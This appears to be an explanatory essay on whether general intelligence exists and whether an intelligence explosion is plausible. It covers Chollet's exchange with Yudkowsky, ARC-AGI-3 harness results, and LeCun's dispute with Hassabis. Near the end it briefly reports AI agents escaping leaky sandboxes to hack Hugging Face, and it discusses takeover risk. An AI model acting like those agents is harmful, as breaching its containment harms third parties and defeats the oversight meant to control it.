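Pinker lists unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and deception, and expects each to need its own remedy. He doesn't think a machine will seek power of its own accord. Aaronson replied that a machine wouldn't have to seek power to be dangerous. He pointed out that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them.

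In the dialogue with Deutsch, Pinker went further than his list. He said that somebody might use AI to engineer a "supervirus", and that we don't know whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers. The AI would not need general intelligence for this. It would only have to be a good tool for biology, used by a person who wants to kill. So by Pinker's own account, a world with only gadgets could still suffer a catastrophe. His main reassurance was that sophisticated systems take large organisations to build, and that a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined.

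Kelly's latest figures make that less comforting. He estimates that the cost of a given AI capability halves every six or seven months. At seven months, that is about seventeen halvings in ten years, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost less than $10,000. Kelly welcomes this because everyone could then own an AI as good as today's best. The teenager could own one too. Companies and governments would by then have far stronger systems, but Pinker said nobody can answer whether those would be enough.

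## Chollet: intelligence has limits, and AGI can be built

Kelly and Pinker doubt both that AI will take over and that it will be a cure-all. François Chollet is harder to classify, because he wrote one of the best-known essays against the intelligence explosion and now runs a company trying to build AGI. He also created Keras, a widely used software library for training neural networks, and the ARC tests, which use puzzles to measure how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems.

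Chollet published the essay on 27 November 2017 as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility". Nine days after it appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky had been writing about self-improving programs since 1998. He set out only to test whether Chollet's arguments against an explosion were valid, not to prove that one would happen.

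### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet wrote in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that the "no free lunch" theorem proves it. According to the theorem, if every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving problems does better on average than blind guessing.

Strings of three binary digits are enough to show why. Suppose a program sees the first two digits and guesses the third. One program always repeats the second digit, and another always guesses the opposite.

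| String | Repeat the last digit | Switch to the other digit |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | right | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A more intelligent program would also score four out of eight. Each pair of opening digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another, so any guess is right for one string and wrong for the other.

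The result depends on counting all eight strings equally. Suppose the world produces 000 40% of the time and 111 40% of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining 20%. The program that repeats is then right about 87% of the time, and the program that switches is right about 13% of the time. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to this world because there is a pattern.

Yudkowsky bases his reply on the fact that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in most of them the past is no guide to the future. In ours, a coin that has landed heads a million times will probably land heads again. He quotes Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

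Yudkowsky then shows how one learner can be more general than another, using a rule for predicting coin flips that goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that every tendency is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails,

probability that the next flip is heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

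Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half before the first flip and five sixths after four heads and no tails. The rule works for any coin, whichever way it is biased, and does little worse than a constant fifty-fifty guess when the coin is fair. If a coin lands heads 90 times in 100, applying the rule flip by flip gives the actual sequence about 700 trillion times the probability that the constant guess gives it. If the coin lands heads only 50 times, the constant guess does better, but only by a factor of eight.

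A program that always puts the chance of heads at 73% does perfectly on coins that land heads 73% of the time and badly on others. Laplace's rule nearly matches it on those coins after a couple of hundred flips and also works on all the others. A person can do everything the rule does and also notice a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, where the rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that goes further than people can. It considers every pattern that a program could generate and favours the simplest, but no real computer can run it.

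This is an order of breadth. It doesn't place every pair of minds, so it is no help in ranking Kelly's octopus against his blue whale, but it is enough to make "more general" meaningful. What the theorem rules out is universal intelligence, which nobody needs in order to run a laboratory or to overpower humanity. The theorem also applies to people as much as to machines. If it showed that AGI was impossible, it would show that human scientists were impossible too. (Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, also denies that human intelligence is general.)

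### Octopuses, feral children and civilisation

Chollet's other arguments are about actual minds. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.

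Yudkowsky granted that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too specialised to learn to control eight arms. But people also learn with other parts of the brain. They drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did, and he expected people could learn to steer a robot octopus from a console. In his view, people can cope with a far wider range of problems than octopuses, and this explains why only people have walked on the Moon.

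Chollet's argument from culture is stronger. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, mathematics, computers and other people. He therefore expects that a superhuman brain placed in a human body today would achieve about as much as a clever contemporary person. Otherwise, he argues, people with extremely high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

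The argument from IQ is weak because human brains differ so little. Nobody has a brain a hundred times the normal size or one that runs ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that no human could reach the Moon, since the cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets. Chollet could answer that the difference between people and chimpanzees is largely due to civilisation, since people 10,000 years ago had brains like ours and no rockets either. That is a fair answer about people, but a machine doesn't have to wait for a civilisation to develop. Developers train language models on much of what civilisation has written, and the models can use its computers from the start.

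Chollet also argued that only civilisation as a whole could create a superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not build something greater than itself, just as no individual human can. Yudkowsky replied that single systems sometimes outdo the collective effort of humanity. After three days of playing against itself, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of the board game Go that people had accumulated over many centuries. A large group can also do worse than one person, as in 1999, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who were coordinating their moves online.

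Both examples are games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of them in a day. Civilisation, which Yudkowsky suggested also taught itself by a kind of self-play, had to test its ideas about crops and diseases on real ones. He is right that no theorem separates Go from science, but the success of AlphaGo Zero is still poor evidence about fields in which the only way to learn the result of an action is to wait for it.

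### The environment as the bottleneck

Chollet concluded that our environment, not our brain, now limits our intelligence. He applied the point to AI research and wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". If so, a machine with a better brain would not speed up the process much.

Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new laboratory experiments, and guessed that they might make progress fifty times faster. He thought that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. Both figures are guesses, and the first is bold. If the researchers still had to wait as long for results, a fiftyfold gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of the time in AI research today. But Yudkowsky assumed that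 they would switch to smaller, quicker experiments, which would also cut the waiting.

A machine with better judgement could also speed up the research without thinking any faster. For example, it might choose its experiments so well that it needed half as many as a human expert to reach the same result.

In Chollet's terms, computing power is part of the environment, while the brain chooses the experiments. The better brain in this example would get the same result from half the computing, which would loosen the environment's limit but not remove it, because the remaining experiments would still have to run. Chollet's claim about brains would hold only if people already chose their experiments about as well as anything could, and his argument doesn't show that they do.

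### Linear progress from exponential effort

Chollet had another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which he first gave in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*. He argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The world has also put exponentially growing resources into it. Yet he says progress has been linear, with physicists achieving about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and mathematics moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. He thinks this is because each advance makes the next one harder, as researchers need longer training, work in narrower fields and spend more of their effort on communication. More generally, he argues that when one part of a complex system starts to improve itself, the other parts become bottlenecks.

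Yudkowsky broadly accepted this as a description of recent science, but he blamed human institutions and human biology for it. Every new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas a program can copy another program's knowledge. He rejected Chollet's more general claim that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor, and cited the world economy. That is a good counter-example, but it isn't alarming, because an economy growing exponentially at 3% a year still takes more than twenty years to double. The danger depends on how fast the curve rises, which can't be determined just from whether growth is linear or exponential.

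Chollet's description, if correct, shows how much effort progress requires but sets no limit on its speed. Suppose research effort doubles every fifteen years and the rate of progress stays constant. Each doubling of effort then produces fifteen years of progress. If AI doubled the effective effort every year, the same relation would produce fifteen years of progress every year. To rule this out, Chollet would have to show that AI can't increase effort that quickly, or that inputs AI doesn't supply, such as laboratory time, would limit the speed of progress.

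He also wrote that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve looks exponential at first and flattens later, so a few years of very fast progress in AI would not prove him wrong. But the curve could flatten only after machines have far surpassed human researchers, and then the limit would offer little reassurance.

Mathematics has sped up since Chollet wrote. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Mathematics needs no laboratories, so by Chollet's account it has fewer bottlenecks than other sciences, which makes it a natural place for progress to first exceed the linear trend.

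### Intelligence as efficient learning

Two years after the essay, Chollet (2019) set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* to define intelligence in a way that lets us compare systems with each other and with people. This separates him from Kelly, who thought that "smarter than humans" meant nothing.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over a stated range of tasks. Skill alone is not enough, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reports, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

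intelligence = average over the tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task differs from what the system met in training. Suppose two programs learn the same game to the same standard, and the difficulty is 8 in some arbitrary unit. One starts with 1 unit of prior knowledge and needs 3 units of experience, so it scores 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The other also starts with 1 unit but needs 39 units of experience, so it scores 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. The first program is ten times as intelligent at this task, although the two play equally well. The blogger pgpbpadilla similarly concludes that if two systems do a task perfectly, the one that started with more prior knowledge counts as less smart.

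Chollet's definition ties generality to the range of tasks a system can learn efficiently. A system that learns efficiently across a thousand kinds of task is more general than one that does so across ten, and a system doesn't have to cover every task to be general. The definition therefore allows degrees of general intelligence, in the sense of breadth, and excludes only universal intelligence. It also produces a single number once someone has chosen the tasks and their weights.

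Chollet has spoken of general intelligence in this sense ever since. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that if our environment were static and predictable, evolution could have written all our behaviour into our genes. "Instead, we have general intelligence," he said, and explained it as the ability to learn efficiently and adapt to things we have never seen before. He was probably denying universal intelligence in the 2017 essay and affirming breadth in the interview, so the two are compatible even though they sound like opposites. In July 2017, four months before the essay, he had already written that human cognition was capable of "extreme generalization" and that the AI of the time was not.

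That reading resolves the apparent contradiction but weakens the essay. If people have general intelligence in the sense of breadth, a machine may have it too. The remark that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" is then no reassurance about such a machine, and the essay's case depends on bottlenecks.

### A ball that is already nearly round

Chollet has more recently given another reason to doubt runaway intelligence. In a post on X, he complained that people see intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height". He called it a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and said that increasing it was more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. The programmer Alex Towell quotes and criticises the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell calls the post recent, and his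 essay appeared on 10 April, apparently in 2026, so Chollet probably wrote it that spring. Chollet had made a related point years earlier in the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that intelligence arises from brain, body and environment together and is not a property like the height of a building.

The ratio in the post is the one from 2019, which measures how well a learner converts experience into knowledge that works in new situations. It must have an upper bound, because nobody can learn a fact from evidence that doesn't contain it. Chollet therefore denies that intelligence can rise forever, and he thinks people are already near the limit. He isn't denying here that intelligence can be a scalar, since a ratio is a number.

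An upper bound on learning efficiency is not an upper bound on what a system can do. Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master a task, and a person needs 110. A machine that also needs 110 might go through them in a second, while the person takes a month, and then pass the skill to a million copies of itself. In Chollet's terms, the machine and the person are equally intelligent, as are Aaronson's sped-up Einstein and the original.

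Chollet says that people can also get most of the machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from tools. Towell answers that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let its owner think about 500 at once. People can hold only about seven items in mind, by the usual estimate, so they miss patterns that involve hundreds. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had struggled with that problem for decades, even with supercomputers.

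Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool, and that biologists now use it. By his definition it isn't very intelligent, since it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had worked out by experiment. But this makes his definition less useful for judging danger or benefit, because a system can be a mediocre learner by his measure and still do something that no person can. If it does so in many fields and pursues goals of its own, it no longer resembles a tool that people use.

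The evidence that people are close to the limit is also weak. Towell accepts this claim partly because people score about 85% on ARC puzzles, while AI systems scored much lower at the time. But Chollet designed those puzzles to be easy for people, so a high human score can't show how much better than people a learner could be.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet built the ARC tests to measure intelligence as he defines it, so each puzzle must be new to whoever attempts it. The first two versions were static puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small two-dimensional games with no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, says this tests planning, memory and exploration. The score also depends on efficiency, because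 a system that wins after a huge number of random moves has learned little from each one.

At the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI models scored below 1%. Within eight months a model had scored 100%, though the result depended on the set-up. To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines what it remembers.

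| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best models at launch | below 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% | |

OpenAI had become interested in the harness during the summer, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with the new settings.

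According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness now also lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Astra still scored 37 points less with it. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect result to the harness used for it. That goes too far if that harness supplies only memory, because the model still had to discover the rules of the games. A person who had to forget most of their reasoning after every few moves would also do badly.

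The gap between the two scores supports one claim in Chollet's 2017 essay, that the same "brain" would perform very differently in different environments. But an engineer overcame the environmental bottleneck by changing two settings, whereas Chollet had written as if the environment could improve only at the pace of a civilisation.

ARC Prize reacted to Astra's September result with some admiration. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces posts in which the foundation reported that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels and built the most precise symbolic model of new environments the foundation had seen. In one game Astra kept compact notes on the state of each mechanism and on what each control did. If people were close to the best possible performance, a machine should not have been able to beat them on almost every level. Chollet can answer that his ratio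 counts all of a system's experience, including its training, and that before its first game Astra had been trained on far more text than any person has read. By that measure it may still be a much less efficient learner than a human. This answer is consistent, but it again separates what Chollet calls intelligence from what a machine can do with a new problem.

Chollet has always said that passing one of his tests does not amount to AGI. In a 2025 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he called the first version the most basic test of its kind and said that people didn't appreciate how simple it was. A system that passed it had some ability to adapt but might still be far from human intelligence. When OpenAI's o3 did well on that version in December 2024, he proposed a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people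 and hard for AI. Releasing new versions is a fair way to search for the remaining gaps, although critics could call each one a moving goalpost. It is fair only if the search can fail, and by his criterion it would fail once AGI arrived.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, also rejected the suggestion by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Astra's score proved it was an AGI. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks whose answers are hard to check. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still finding faults in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. The result still matters. In 2017 Chollet called the AI of the day hyper-specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go. A model that also writes, programs and proves theorems has now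 learned games it had never seen, on the test he designed to detect that ability.

### Ndea and its one factor

In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a research company. It combines deep learning, which is good at intuitive pattern recognition, with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, the founders think program synthesis is about where deep learning was in 2012, just before its great success.

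They want more than a better learning method. In Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the company's profile on the start-up investor's website, they write that they want to use AGI to achieve "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime". They describe a factory for scientific advancement and list drug discovery, sustainable energy and space exploration among the fields that AGI will help. They say faster science "hinges on one factor", AI capable of independent invention and discovery. In a launch thread quoted in Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia*, Chollet wrote that the company wants to tackle every scientific problem its technology can solve. VentureBeat promised AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight" in its headline about the launch, which is preserved in Best of AI's *Forget Nvidia* (2025).

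This is a general-purpose benefit from one technology, much like what larger AI companies promise, and it is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 essay. He wrote then that our environment was the bottleneck and that improving one part of a system only exposes the limits of the others. If that is true of science, its acceleration can't depend on one factor.

The best way to reconcile the two is to treat AI as part of the environment. Chollet said that civilisation progresses by building better tools, and that future AIs would contribute to this. An AI that can invent would be such a tool, and a company that develops and sells its inventions would be an ordinary part of the economy. He can also distinguish invention from output. In May 2024 he wrote that using language models to produce a hundred times more papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison 2024). On this view, science has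 plenty of text and labour but lacks new ideas, and Ndea would supply them. That would speed up research across civilisation without any machine outpacing civilisation as a whole.

This explains why he can want AGI and still doubt the explosion, but not why the gains should be unprecedented. By his own account, each earlier tool, including the computer, only kept scientific progress linear. If an inventing machine is different, invention must have been the bottleneck. But invention is what scientists' brains do, and he had said that brains were not the bottleneck, at least in AI research. AI research is also a science, so a machine that could speed up every other science should also speed up the building of better machines, which is the intelligence explosion he called implausible.

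Chollet may have changed his mind about bottlenecks in the seven years between the essay and the company, which would not be inconsistent. But his post about the ball probably dates from 2026, when Ndea was already promising its factory. If people are close to the limit of intelligence, AGI can't transform science by being much more intelligent than scientists, so it has to do so through speed, memory and numbers. Advantages large enough to produce unprecedented progress would also make a hostile or badly controlled system dangerous, despite the limit on intelligence. If the advantages are small, because people with good tools already have most of them, Ndea's promise is hard to believe.

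Chollet could say that the danger also requires a machine with harmful goals, or people who misuse it, and that good design can prevent this. In *What Worries Me About AI* (2018), he warned developers against using AI to manipulate people and urged them to give users control of it as a tool. But the argument for good design is about goals and control, and he would need it however close human intelligence already is to its limit.

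## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

Chollet accepts that people have general intelligence of a limited kind, but Yann LeCun denies it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. In December 2025, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

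LeCun and Hassabis both expect machines to match people in every intellectual field. They differ on how soon this will happen and on whether "general" is the right word for human intelligence.

### The exchange

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's complaint that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, where playing well means searching a huge tree of possible moves, which brains don't have the memory to do. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

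LeCun thinks human intelligence seems general to us only because we can't conceive of the problems we can't solve. In a 2024 lecture at Columbia University, described in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024), he said that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine. That is true, but we can imagine many problems that we can't solve. People invented chess, for example, and can say exactly what perfect play would be, yet nobody plays perfectly.

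In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), an interview for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun said that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess. But the gadget can't do anything else, so losing to it doesn't show that human intelligence lacks breadth.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well on every possible problem. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no free lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and AI foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) are both approximately Turing machines. He added that it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains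 that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation. But he said it is very inefficient at most computations when resources are limited, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

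### The Turing-machine argument

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. With the right table, it can carry out any calculation that any known computer can. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time could follow the same rules. Brains and real computers only approximate the machine because their memory is finite.

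This is a very low bar for generality, since a 1980s home computer with enough extra storage would also meet it, and nobody would call that computer intelligent. Hassabis is also talking about learning, so his claim requires a machine that can find the right program as well as run it. Deutsch's similar argument did not settle that point.

LeCun is right that brains can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions, and learning the rest with "enough time, memory and data" can require far more memory than a brain has. If each square in a ten-by-ten grid is either black or white, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible pictures. Suppose a rule labels each picture "yes" or "no". For nearly all such rules, the shortest full description is about as long as the list of all 10<sup>30</sup> answers. A brain that could store 10<sup>15</sup> answers, which is a generous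 guess, would have room for only a million-billionth of the list.

But nearly all of these rules are noise. As in Yudkowsky's answer to the no free lunch theorem, the rules that matter are the ones with a pattern, such as "yes if the picture shows the letter A". LeCun's point about functions rules out only universal intelligence, which Hassabis hadn't claimed. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a 2025 blog post, likewise objects that LeCun's denial works only if "general" covers all possible problems.

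His point about efficiency is stronger, because it also applies to problems that people care about. In the interview, he recalled that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program in the 1950s called the General Problem Solver. They thought it could solve any problem they could state as a search, as long as they could check the answer. But most searches take far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 cities, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years, and with 25 cities it would need nearly ten million years. Mathematicians now solve much larger cases exactly, but they do it by exploiting the structure of the problem.

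The essay *Paradigms for computation* argues that solving any problem is trivial for a machine without limits, and that all the difficulty of explaining human thought begins once resources are scarce. Arguments about what is possible in principle still have some use. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* discusses an old argument that no machine could play chess. A program that follows every line of play to the end would play perfectly given unlimited time, which refutes that argument. But Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 47 years after Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. The Turing-machine argument likewise shows that no law of computation forbids a general machine, but not how much speed, data or money one would need.

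Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 is much better evidence, because it concerns what people have done with real brains in limited time. LeCun and three co-authors responded to Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range would have to include aircraft design, contract law and number theory, none of which existed when our brains evolved. They also grant that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is general intelligence in the sense of breadth.

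### What LeCun expects instead

LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people "in all domains, including science". He has also said in lectures that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where they are intelligent.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). LeCun expects such a system too. He told Manyika that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". So he accepts most of what others call AGI, and he has used several other names for it or for something close to it.

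| Term | What LeCun means by it |
|---|---|
| Advanced machine intelligence (AMI) | The kind of intelligence seen in animals and people, including an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan. It need not reach the human level. |
| Human-level AI | All the capabilities of people, perhaps with better performance in some domains |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Advanced intelligence, under a name that assumes nothing about whether people are general |
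| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) | The ability to learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that they can't do |

The last term comes from the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, who want it to replace AGI as the aim of the field. They require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that seven well-known definitions of AGI each fail in some way. Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because those abilities are not general. OpenAI's economic definition is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

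SAI avoids the problem of feasibility because the system only has to be able to learn each task, not to have mastered them all at once. The measure of progress is how fast it learns. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But if one learner can learn to specialise in either, it is general even though the specialists it produces are not. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but one of their main objections to his is that he calls such a system general.

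SAI doesn't clearly meet their own standards either. A system has to be able to exceed people at *any* task people can do, and checking this fully would require the same growing list of tasks as OpenAI's definition. Researchers could test a sample of unfamiliar tasks instead, but they would have to decide which tasks count. The paper includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", and it leaves others to define utility. Which of two systems adapts faster then depends on how much weight each task gets, as does any single ranking of minds.

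### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun has changed employers, but his research aims have stayed largely the same. At Meta, his group adopted the name "advanced machine intelligence" because its members disliked "AGI". In a 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he explained that they pronounced the abbreviation *ami*, French for "friend". He wanted systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, keep a consistent memory, and plan their actions to fulfil an objective.

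Such a system needs what he calls a world model, which predicts the result of an action:

predicted next state = *f*(current state, action)

To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks one that should lead to the goal state. Predicting every detail of a video is hopeless because too much of it is unpredictable. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore learns a simplified description of the scene and makes its predictions in terms of that description. He compares this to the gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without tracking the position of every molecule.

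LeCun argues that large language models don't plan like this and will never reach human-level intelligence. Meta's decision to use them anyway in its pursuit of superintelligence contributed to his departure in November 2025. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, had raised over $1 billion by spring 2026, according to Brown University (2026). It builds world models for industry, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'I think he's completely deluded'*.

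At Brown, LeCun called it "complete BS" that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence. He was objecting to the method, since he has raised money to pursue a similar goal in a different way.

### Why he dismisses extinction

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gives several reasons, and nearly all would still hold if he accepted the term "general intelligence".

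One of LeCun's arguments is that today's systems are too weak. In 2024 he said they understood the world less well than a housecat. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported these remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The two exceptions matter a great deal because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so an intelligence explosion would need these skills first, and because hackers attack software.

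He has also argued that language models can't stay on course for long. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, then

probability that *n* steps are all correct = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would complete 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. It need not apply to a model that checks its work, and a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is hard to explain if models can't do that. LeCun distinguishes "pure" language models from newer systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. The distinction is fair, but it means we can't infer much about the systems in use from the limits of pure models.

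AMI Labs is trying to build machines that understand the physical world and plan ahead, and if it succeeds, this reason for calm will no longer hold.

LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Pinker says the same, and Aaronson's reply to him, that a machine can do great harm in pursuit of some other goal, applies to LeCun too. LeCun's argument therefore also needs his claim that designers can choose the machine's goals. In his 2022 position paper on autonomous machine intelligence, the machine plans its actions to minimise a cost, part of which is built in so that training can't change it. He expects people to remain in charge of such machines as a professor is in charge of brilliant doctoral students, though he notes that a student, unlike the machine, is supposed to become independent.

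A fixed objective would make a machine more predictable, but somebody still has to write the right one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. If he is right, the agents caused harm while carrying out their instructions, without any wish to dominate. He called such incidents totally preventable, but also said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. His confidence about extinction therefore depends on better engineering than he sees at those labs. In Seoul he said that, with proper standards, AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which works only when an accident is small enough to leave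 time for correction.

Of LeCun's reasons, the one closest to his denial of generality is that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear. This may well describe progress so far. But Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure AI by how quickly it learns new skills, and a machine that does better on that measure will progress less gradually in a new field.

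LeCun's case that AI is safe barely depends on his denial that human intelligence is general. Without the denial, he could still say that today's AI is weak and that engineers will control what comes later. The denial alone would give him no reason to think machines safe once they surpass people at everything people can do. His argument about control matters most because it is meant to hold for those machines too.

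In 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. He favours open-source AI for this reason. His fear makes sense only if AI will be extremely powerful, but it doesn't require any machine to be universal.

### Whether the benefits need generality

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI can be groundbreaking without being general, because people do not have general intelligence and are still "quite useful". The same argument applies to danger, since people have conquered each other and wiped out other species without having universal intelligence.

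Some of the benefits LeCun hopes for could come from separate tools. He told Manyika that the promise of AI for science is "enormous" and mentioned chronic diseases, cancer, batteries and new materials. He pointed out that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. A company could build one model for proteins and another for batteries, and neither would have to be very general.

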